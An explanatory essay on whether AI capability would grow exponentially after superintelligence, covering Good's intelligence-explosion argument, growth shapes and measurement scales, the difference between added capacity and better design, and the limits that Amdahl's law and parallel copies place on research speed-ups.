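# Would intelligence grow exponentially after superintelligence? Raw capacity, better design and the returns to cognitive effort

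## What would it mean for intelligence to grow exponentially?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines build even better ones, which build better ones in turn, until their abilities far exceed those of any human. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. Later writers often call it "the singularity", though some use the word loosely for any technical change too fast to predict, and others use it strictly for a quantity that goes to infinity by a fixed date. The process would lead to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

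Popular accounts tend to call this sort of growth exponential. That is a claim about pace, and Good's argument doesn't settle the pace.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fits into a few lines:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
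2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

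The trouble is between the third line and the fourth. Grant that every machine can design a better one. It remains open how much better the next one is, and how long it takes to arrive. Chalmers, who rebuilt the argument with numbered premises, calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also describes how it might fail. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that sequence is better than its maker, for ever, exactly as Good's argument requires, and yet the entire infinite series ends up only about 21% above its starting point. If each generation instead improved on the last by a steady 10%, forty-nine generations would bring a hundredfold gain, which is the multiple of human intelligence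 that Chalmers offers as a possible mark of superintelligence. (He points out that the argument needs only enough steps to get there, so nobody has to defend the thesis all the way to infinity.)

The argument also needs a premise about how long each generation takes. At one generation a month, forty-nine generations take about four years. If the first took a month and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the forty-ninth would take longer than the universe has existed. Chalmers gets his "soon after" by adding the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

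In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a different argument that does include a timetable. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as good as human engineers take over the work of doubling it. Once their speed has doubled, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, since thinking faster is different from thinking better. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues raise a corresponding objection to Good's argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), where they point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder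 to find or if some other input limits the feedback loop.

### The quantities that could grow

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to designing better AI systems, which then contribute more, with or without human help. This broad definition is close to the one used by the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which includes cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Other writers reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but we can infer very little from that alone about how fast AI systems will improve.

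The more demanding idea is self-sustaining acceleration, where the growth rate of AI progress rises even though human labour, computing hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from an "intelligence explosion", which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good used the phrase without that condition, and much disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion is likely comes from people using it in these two ways.

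The answer also depends on what is supposed to be growing. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches the old level with half the compute, *A* has doubled. By Cunningham and colleagues' figure, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, *A* rose 700-fold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by *A*, so a developer with three times the hardware and twice the efficiency has six times the effective compute.

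Capability, written *Q*, is what a system can do, as distinct from what it costs to train or run. Efficiency, *A*, has a natural unit, because a system that is twice as efficient needs half the compute, and two people who measure it for the same task should agree. "Twice as capable" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for *Q*.

### Shapes of growth

The easiest way to tell kinds of growth apart is to look at how long each successive doubling takes. In the table below, the first doubling takes two years for every process.

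| Shape of growth | 1st doubling (years) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2,046 years |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 years |
| Super-exponential, no singularity | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 years |
| Singular | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | just under 4 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the proportional growth rate keeps rising and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential.

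Ord's subject is the difference between the last two rows. In both, the doubling times shrink towards zero. In the singular row, which is Solomonoff's timetable, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to four years, and by then the quantity has passed every finite level. In the row above it, the doubling times are two years divided by one, two, three, four and so on. A hundred doublings take a little over ten years, but the sum of the times has no limit, so the quantity is still finite at every date.

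Ord thinks that recent work has conflated these two cases because, in the most common growth formula, all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Under other formulas it need not. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would have no vertical asymptote. So rising growth rates alone are not evidence of a singularity. Even when a model does have a singularity, that is mainly a sign of the model's limits. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become infinite, and the formula can still describe the years before it breaks down well.

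In ordinary speech, "exponential" has come to mean "very fast". An online *Summary* of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes intelligence as growing "at an accelerating rate, creating exponential or hyperbolic growth". (Hyperbolic growth is the best-known singular kind.) Exponential growth does accelerate in the sense that it adds more each year than the year before, but its proportional rate is constant and can be tiny. Savings at 2% interest, for example, grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

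In most models of self-improving AI, steady exponential growth is a borderline case, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "knife-edge". It requires the feedback from better AI to faster research to have exactly the right strength. If the feedback is weaker, the growth rate falls over time, and if it is stronger, the growth rate rises.

The knife-edge applies to a loop that runs on fixed outside inputs. Many technologies have improved exponentially for decades, but their inputs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. So a long exponential record in AI, built with more researchers and chips every year, is weak evidence that the loop would stay exponential if those inputs stopped growing. Ord cautions that the knife-edge is sharp partly because of the formula economists like to use,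 and that a minimum time for each trip round the loop could also pull growth back towards an exponential.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

These shapes all describe how a number changes over time, so applying them to intelligence requires choosing a way to measure it. Chalmers pointed out that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

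In chess, the same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Ord explains that Elo reflects a more basic quantity, playing strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, with some constants added for historical reasons. By convention, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points every year, its Elo grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising by a third each year and doubling about every two years and five months. Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

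One well-known argument against rapid growth is that exponential improvements in hardware produce only linear gains in performance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that this holds for chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with transistor counts. But where performance is measured in Elo, a linear gain is also an exponential gain in playing strength, so linear gains alone are not enough to support the argument. The weather and protein results have to be considered separately because their scores are not built like Elo.

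The two most common yardsticks for general AI progress raise the same difficulty. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and any single benchmark soon becomes useless for tracking progress, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it within a few years or even months. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and looked for one capability number per model and one difficulty number per benchmark that would best reproduce the scores. Their formula is

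score = σ(α(*Q* − *D*)),

where *Q* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The S-curve makes this scale closely related to Elo. On any given benchmark, each extra unit of *Q* multiplies the odds of success (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) by a constant factor, so *Q* behaves like a logarithm. It also has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, which gives GPT-4 a score of 1.60 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, or 66% higher. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well but shrink the difference to 9%. (The published index uses another rescaling.) Percentage growth in the ECI is therefore meaningless, but gaps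 between scores can still be compared. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, released between the two models, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 wherever the zero is.

The other yardstick is the time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at some chosen success rate, usually 50%. Minutes have a real zero, so here it does make sense to talk of doubling. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures and found that their capability score goes up roughly in step with the logarithm of the horizon. The fit explained 85% of the variation, and it has this form:

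time horizon = exp(3.69 × *Q* − 4.58).

One unit of capability thus multiplies the horizon by about 40. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a little over one unit, corresponds to a horizon about 48 times as long. At the measured frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 each year. The same progress can therefore be accurately described as linear in capability units or exponential in horizon length.

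The input side also involves a logarithm. Ho and colleagues assume that, within a family of models trained by the same recipe, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and they count better algorithms as a saving of compute. Each doubling of *effective* compute therefore adds the same fixed amount to *Q*. On their average slope, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is worth about a 500-fold increase in effective compute. That figure is very uncertain, since the slope comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, which individually give answers from about 200-fold to about 6,000-fold. The form of the relation matters more here than the number. If the relation holds, capability grows linearly when effective compute grows exponentially.

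The question still has meaning. For a feedback loop, the useful scale is research output, meaning how much faster AI research goes when the models doing it gain a point on the index. Researchers can try to measure this effect, and Cunningham and colleagues build their test for self-sustaining acceleration around it. But we can't defend a forecast based on the shape of a curve without asking what the vertical axis measures.

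### What a change of scale leaves alone

Ord's most useful result here is that whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, while whether there is a singularity depends on it much less. The logarithm of a quantity that follows the third row of the table grows as a plain exponential, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line. In a singularity, a quantity passes every finite level before some date. Its logarithm does too, at the same date, because the logarithm of something that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other, so a researcher who prefers strength and one who prefers Elo would still agree about whether there is one.

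The exception is a pair of measures where one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Ord illustrates it with mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose that an AI system gets one step in a hundred wrong, and that its error rate then falls in a straight line to zero over ten months. At the start it averages 100 steps between failures. After five months it averages 200, after nine months 1,000, and three days before the end about 10,000. At ten months the average is infinite. This is a hyperbolic singularity, even though reliability has only risen from 99% to 100%. Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement a coordinate singularity. The standard example is the edge of a black hole, where the first published solution contained an infinity that physicists took decades to trace to the coordinates.

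Ord argues that METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures and could in principle go to infinity just as harmlessly. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test set, however long the task. It might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. Effective compute has a similar weakness. Ord doubts that current methods, even with unlimited effective compute, would produce skill in fields where nobody has a clean way to score an answer, because so much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check.

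Chalmers described an explosion without using the word "intelligence", as something that needs a capacity that can be used to increase itself. Programming ability is an example, because better programmers build systems that program better still. Whether another capacity, such as scientific judgement, also explodes depends on how closely it tracks the self-increasing one. He thought this link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he regarded both as open questions.

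## What separates more capacity from better design?

More capacity means more of what a developer already has: faster processing, more copies of a system or more compute. Better design means a change to the algorithm, the architecture or the training method. The two are interchangeable when measured in effective compute, since a developer can double it either by buying twice as many chips or by finding a training method that needs half as many. But a better design might do things that no amount of extra capacity would, so it could matter which of them drives growth after superintelligence.

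### Faster minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a mailing-list post about superintelligence, wrote that however much you speed up a dog's brain, you won't get the equivalent of a human one. He called a human-like brain running at a higher clock speed a *weak superintelligence*. It might be an upload, a working copy of a person's brain in software, which at a thousand times normal speed would think a thousand times as many thoughts in a day. A *strong superintelligence* is qualitatively superior as well as faster, so perhaps no human brain could match it at any speed. Bostrom attributed that last idea to "some people" and suspected that the line between weak and strong was not clear-cut.

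Weak superintelligence requires very little new design. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom argued that a human-level AI would become weakly superintelligent through hardware upgrades alone, even if nobody improved its software again. He assumed that processor speed doubles every 18 months, which gives a thousandfold speed-up in 15 years. A 2005 postscript describes a different route to strong superintelligence, which is to run an upload on a fast computer and then improve its architecture until it is functionally superior to a human mind.

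Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence instead of two. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's summary of the definition in the forum reference entry *Speed superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). The new form, collective superintelligence, is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any existing system. In 1998, Bostrom had refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

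The distinction depends mostly on the word "qualitatively", which Bostrom explains by analogy. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists two comparisons: the gap between people and other animals, and the gap between people with and without a particular cognitive ability.

Bostrom thinks that speed, collective and quality superintelligence could each build the other two over the long run, so their *indirect* reach is the same. Their *direct* reach depends on the task. Speed suits a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last, while a collective suits work that divides into independent parts. Quality might solve problems that neither of the others could solve directly.

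The reading guide argues that a fast mind should do at least as well at everything as a comparable collective, because a collective has to divide up the task, its members have to communicate, and it can't finish any single piece of work as quickly. Ten people looking for a fact online will probably find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person running at ten times the speed will find it in a tenth of the time. The guide considers an exception, which is that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but argues that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. That works for a flexible mind, but more speed wouldn't remove a fixed blind spot.

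### Lists of advantages, and a distinction between methods

The distinction between capacity and design is different from the one between hardware and software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of ten advantages of digital minds from Bostrom's book. Bostrom puts the ability to duplicate a mind under software, but a duplicate adds capacity and needs no new idea.

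Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted a similar list into four groups:

- Hardware advantages are faster serial processing, more parallel processing and more memory.
- Self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules (parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information) and a motivation system that the mind can modify, for instance to remove boredom.
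- Co-operative advantages are copying, teamwork without conflicting interests, better communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
- Human handicaps, mostly biases, are things a digital mind might simply lack.

The new modules are the clearest case of design. Sotala describes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", which would process program code as the visual cortex processes scenes. People see that a blue object is still blue under yellow light without working it out. A mind with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two very different-looking programs do the same thing. Sotala acknowledges that this is speculation. He adds that copying needs only enough machines to run the copies, while nearly all of the other advantages outside hardware need minds that are easy to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of special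 tricks with no compact theory behind it, redesign could be slow even though copying stayed easy.

Chalmers distinguished methods of making minds by whether they are *extendible*, meaning that people can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation alone isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful emulation produces the same mind. He expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. Chalmers also separates thinking faster from thinking better, so he would not count Bostrom's weak superintelligence as a superintelligence.

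But a method can be extendible without any redesign. Chalmers mentions improving a learning algorithm alongside extending the learning process, though only the first is new design. Extending the process means running the same algorithm for longer, which adds capacity.

### Five kinds of improvement

It helps to separate what a developer puts in from what comes out.

| Improvement | Example | What the developer adds | What the result can do |
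|---|---|---|---|
| The same mind, run faster | An upload at a thousand times human speed | Capacity | The same tasks, sooner |
| More copies | One AI system on ten thousand machines | Capacity | More tasks at once |
| A larger model of the same design | The old training recipe with ten times the compute | Capacity | Sometimes new tasks |
| A cheaper algorithm for the same result | Planning software that performs 43,000 times better on the same machine | Design | The same tasks, at lower cost |
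| A design that can do what the old one could not at any practical budget | A layered neural network in place of a single artificial neuron | Design | New tasks |

The planning software is a real case. Sotala cites a report by the US President's science advisers, which found that performance on a production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The algorithms were new designs, but a factory that had the same plan to compute every morning would have benefited just as much from chips that were 43,000 times faster.

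A new ability does not prove that a system has a new design. When a developer trains a larger model by the same method as a smaller one, the larger model may pass tests that the smaller one failed. Sotala suggests this could happen because extra parallel processing might act like a larger working memory, allowing a mind to follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in a single decision.

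The artificial neuron in the last row has a limit that extra capacity can't remove. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights lets it detect that exactly one of two switches is on. With both switches off, the total is zero and the output has to be no, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each switch alone has to push the total over the threshold, so both together also push it over, and the neuron wrongly outputs yes.

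Running this neuron faster produces the same mistake sooner, and a thousand identical copies all make it. But three *different* neurons can solve the problem by majority vote. One answers yes if at least one switch is on, another answers yes unless both are on, and the third always answers no. None of them can solve the problem alone, so the group's ability comes from how they are combined. Adding copies is therefore a pure gain in capacity only if nobody improves how they work together. Bostrom's collective superintelligence involves both capacity and design, since one can improve it by adding members or by organising them better.

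### Simulating a better mind by hand

Bostrom himself gave the strongest reason to doubt that quality is more than a great deal of quantity. In *Re* (1998), a mailing-list reply, he argued that a superintelligence would no doubt be computable. By Church's thesis, a widely accepted hypothesis, a very simple machine with unlimited time and memory can carry out any step-by-step computation. People with enough time and resources could therefore do everything the superintelligence could do by simulating it one step at a time.

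A dog couldn't run the simulation, because that requires following written instructions accurately for as long as it takes. People can do this, so there is at least one real threshold between minds, and people are already past it.

The argument leaves out how long the computation would take. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence needs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. At one operation a second, a person would take about three million years to reproduce one second of thought at the lower figure. Eight billion people could do it in about three and a half hours if they could divide the work perfectly, but many steps couldn't start until others had finished.

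The simulators would also need the program, and whoever wrote it would have done the designing. They could try every possible program instead, but there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs 1,000 bits long, and they would still have to recognise the right one.

Bostrom concluded that, in practice, a superintelligence might have so much more processing power, and find better concepts and rules of thumb so quickly, that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description. He drew a comparison with fluid intelligence, which is closer to raw processing power, and crystallised intelligence, which depends on knowledge and conceptual tools. A gifted child from ancient Rome, brought up today, could do what we do, but Bostrom predicted that no amount of education would make us the equals of superintelligences. He gave no evidence for this prediction.

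### Can enough ordinary thinkers match a better one?

If cost is what matters, the dispute is about how many thinkers we can afford. In support of numbers, Sotala discusses an argument by Bach, who regards companies, governments and universities as intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and expects AI to increase their power without changing its kind. AI workers might also avoid some problems of large organisations, because copies of one system need not have rival interests, and when one copy learns a skill, the others may be able to acquire it directly. Even a weak thinker will eventually find the key idea if it can recognise it. If each try has a one in a thousand chance of success, it needs a thousand tries on average.

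Sotala replies that adding people to an organisation increases its parallel thinking but not its serial speed. He adds that organisations become less efficient as they grow, that small interest groups can take over their goals, and that they can't design new mental modules for their members. The points about size and interest groups apply mainly to human staff, so they count for less against a group of copies. The point about modules is stronger, because a million copies that all lack an ability will still lack it as a group unless some way of arranging them can supply it.

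Bostrom's case for quality concerns problems with many interdependent parts, where nobody can verify a partial solution. Suppose a problem needs three ideas, and on each try an ordinary thinker has one chance in a thousand of finding any given idea, while a better thinker has one chance in ten. If they can check each idea as they go, ordinary thinkers need about 3,000 tries and the better thinker about 30. If they can check only the finished answer, they must get all three ideas right in the same try, which takes ordinary thinkers about a billion tries and the better thinker about a thousand.

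The history of science is relevant here but hard to interpret. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter PhilGoetz observed that there may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers today as in Mozart's time, but there are not 1,000 Mozarts. Using four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, in which case the extra scientists did not increase the rate of significant advances.

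Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and had published a simple experiment early on; each later experiment in the subfield had to be much more complicated. The same commenter doubted that science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s. Both explanations fit a falling yield per scientist. PhilGoetz himself blamed organisation, because a scientific community can absorb only so many results, a limit that would hold back brilliant scientists too. His figures are a reason not to expect output to rise in proportion to headcount, but they are little help in estimating how much more a better thinker would have discovered.

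### When to call an improvement qualitative

The arithmetic about checking ideas suggests a test. Choose a family of tasks of increasing difficulty, a standard of success, a budget and a deadline. Find the lowest cost at which the old design could meet the standard, letting its owners run it faster, copy it, enlarge it and organise the copies in any way they already know. Do the same for the new design, and divide:

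*g* = lowest cost with the old design ÷ lowest cost with the new design.

If *g* stays about the same as tasks get harder, the improvement is equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute. It raises algorithmic efficiency, *A*, by a factor of *g*, and someone with *g* times the capacity wouldn't need it. This happens when thinkers can check their ideas one at a time, where *g* is 100 however many ideas a problem needs. If *g* keeps growing, and the old design needs more compute than is available while the new design doesn't, the improvement is qualitative for those tasks at that level of compute. When thinkers can check only the finished answer, *g* is a million for three ideas and 10²⁰ for ten. A model that treats every better algorithm as a fixed multiple of compute leaves out qualitative improvements.

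The test needs a deadline because spending more money can't always make a job finish sooner. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for the speedup from parallel processors. It implies that if a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of processors will make the whole job more than ten times faster. A design that removes the sequential part could therefore be a qualitative improvement even if it uses the same total amount of computing as the original.

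A larger model of the same design doesn't pass the test for better design, because the old design's owners are allowed to enlarge their model too. Its new abilities are real, but they come from added capacity. The layered network passes only if nobody already knew how to combine single neurons by voting. In practice, it is hard to find the minimum resources the old design needs, because a failure may only mean that nobody has discovered the right way to use it.

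A larger budget can also change which problems only the better thinker can solve. With a million tries and no way to check partial answers, the ordinary thinkers can't solve the three-idea problem, while the better one solves it easily. With ten billion tries, the ordinary thinkers can solve it too, and the better thinker's advantage is in problems that need four to ten ideas.

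## How much do faster thinking and parallel copies add?

The reading guide to Bostrom's book argued that one fast mind can do nearly everything that a group of slower copies can. If so, a developer should prefer faster thinking to more copies. But buying more chips mostly adds copies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, which limits how much extra chips can speed up a single answer.

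### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a project would take one worker 100 days. Ninety-five of those days consist of pieces that different people could do at the same time, and the other five consist of steps that have to follow one another. With *N* workers, the divisible part takes 95/*N* days and the sequential part still takes five. If *p* is the divisible share, the project now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*N* of its original time, and the speed-up is the inverse of that:

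speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

This is Amdahl's law. With *p* at 95%, ten workers finish 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand finish 19.6 times as fast. The speedup never reaches 20, however many workers are added, because the five sequential days remain. Going from a hundred workers to a thousand saves less than a day.

The law can overstate the speedup because it assumes that dividing the work adds no extra work. It also covers only the time needed to finish one fixed job. A million copies can handle a million unrelated customer queries in the time one copy needs for one, and the law puts no ceiling on how many queries can be handled at once.

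Research also has steps that must happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many engineers there are, they can't double its output in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then probably do it all again. AI experiments also have what he calls serial depth. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more compute allows more runs at once without shortening any single run.

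### The stepping-on-toes exponent

Economists usually use a smoother formula, in which the rate of research output is proportional to *L*^λ. Here *L* is the amount of parallel research labour, and λ is the stepping-on-toes exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, a hundred copies produce only ten times as much as one.

| λ | Output of 2 copies | Output of 100 copies | Output of a million copies |
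|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 25 | about 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 16 |

At λ = 0.5, a hundred copies finish a project in a tenth of the time one copy would take, but they use ten times as many working hours in total.

Part of the loss comes from duplication. Trammell points out that two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge, whereas two identical factories make twice as many robots as one. Trammell also suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins. Copies of an AI system are especially prone to duplicating work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of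 them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive, over half chose one of the same two projects, and agents on similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

The other part is coordination, where copies have an advantage over people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He also thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

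He doubts that λ stays constant however large the team gets. A power law with any positive λ implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked, which the robot factory example shows is wrong. Amdahl's law shows how assuming a constant λ could mislead a forecaster. In the 95% example, adding 1% more workers speeds the job up by 0.95% when there is one worker, by 0.5% when there are 19, and by 0.02% when there are 1,000. A forecaster who measured λ on a team of 19 would get 0.5, and using that value for a team of a million would predict a speed-up far above the true 20-fold maximum.

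### Why speed is worth more than copies

A mind that runs 30 times faster can have a large advantage over 30 copies, because it doesn't repeat its own work or spend time explaining things to colleagues, and it speeds up sequential thinking as well as work that can be divided. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a simple model of AI research that sets λ at 0.6, gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, and holds compute fixed. In this model, 30 times as many researchers speed progress up by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8 times. Researchers who think 30 times faster speed it up by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Both together multiply the labour by 900 and the pace of progress by 15. These figures follow from assumed exponents, so they illustrate the difference between speed and copies but aren't evidence for its size.

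The 5.5 falls so far short of 30 because fast thinkers still need experiments. Amdahl's formula covers this too, with waiting in place of sequential work. Suppose the 100-day project consists of 85 days of divisible thinking, five days of sequential thinking and ten days of waiting for experiments. A thousand copies would finish it in about 15 days, and one copy thinking a thousand times faster would finish in about ten. A thousand copies that were also a thousand times faster would still take about ten. Thinking faster does not by itself shorten the wait or reduce the number of experiments needed. More chips could shorten the wait if some of the experiments can run side by side, and a better researcher might need fewer of them.

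The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the blog Noahpinion, says that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed, and that an automated researcher that never stops would do roughly 50 times as much work each week as a human one. That is about right as a count of thinking time, since a 168-hour week at ten times human speed equals 42 forty-hour weeks. But research would move 50 times faster only if no part of it involved waiting.

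### Many tries at the same problem

The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A system that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of finding the answer at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300.

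Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). An open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one try each. With 250 tries, at least one attempt worked for 56% of the faults, compared with 43% for the best single-try system at the time. A computer could test each proposed fix, so finding one that worked was easy. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred tries, even though the samples became more likely to include the right answer.

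Majority voting, for example, picks the most common answer. If 20% of tries give the right answer and 30% make the same mistake, more tries make the vote more likely to pick the mistake. Extra tries also don't help with a problem the system can't solve at all, since the formula gives zero for every *k* when *q* is zero.

Larger projects also need a way to check the work. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Lin, describes how the software company Cursor had a swarm of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. SQLite has a giant set of conformance tests, and the commentary *Cursor Agent Swarms* observes that most real work has nothing like it. Lin acknowledges that an earlier Cursor swarm, which built a web browser from scratch, fell far short of polished software. Anthropic's swarms spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, for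 which no test suite exists. The resulting games had inscrutable interfaces and didn't run at human speed, whether the agents organised themselves, had set roles or took orders from an appointed chief executive.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team that beats a single agent may do so only because it used more computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares teams and single agents with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The single agent could take more steps to make up for working alone. The paper covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The teams ranged from agents that never communicated to ones with a coordinator and direct messages between members. The table gives the change in success rate relative to the single agent.

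| Task | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing real software faults | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory filings while others looked at different material, and the coordinator combined the findings. Teams did badly at Minecraft planning because the work couldn't be divided usefully. A single agent made a wall block by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the block. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the block. Their messages used up a budget that the agents needed for thinking.

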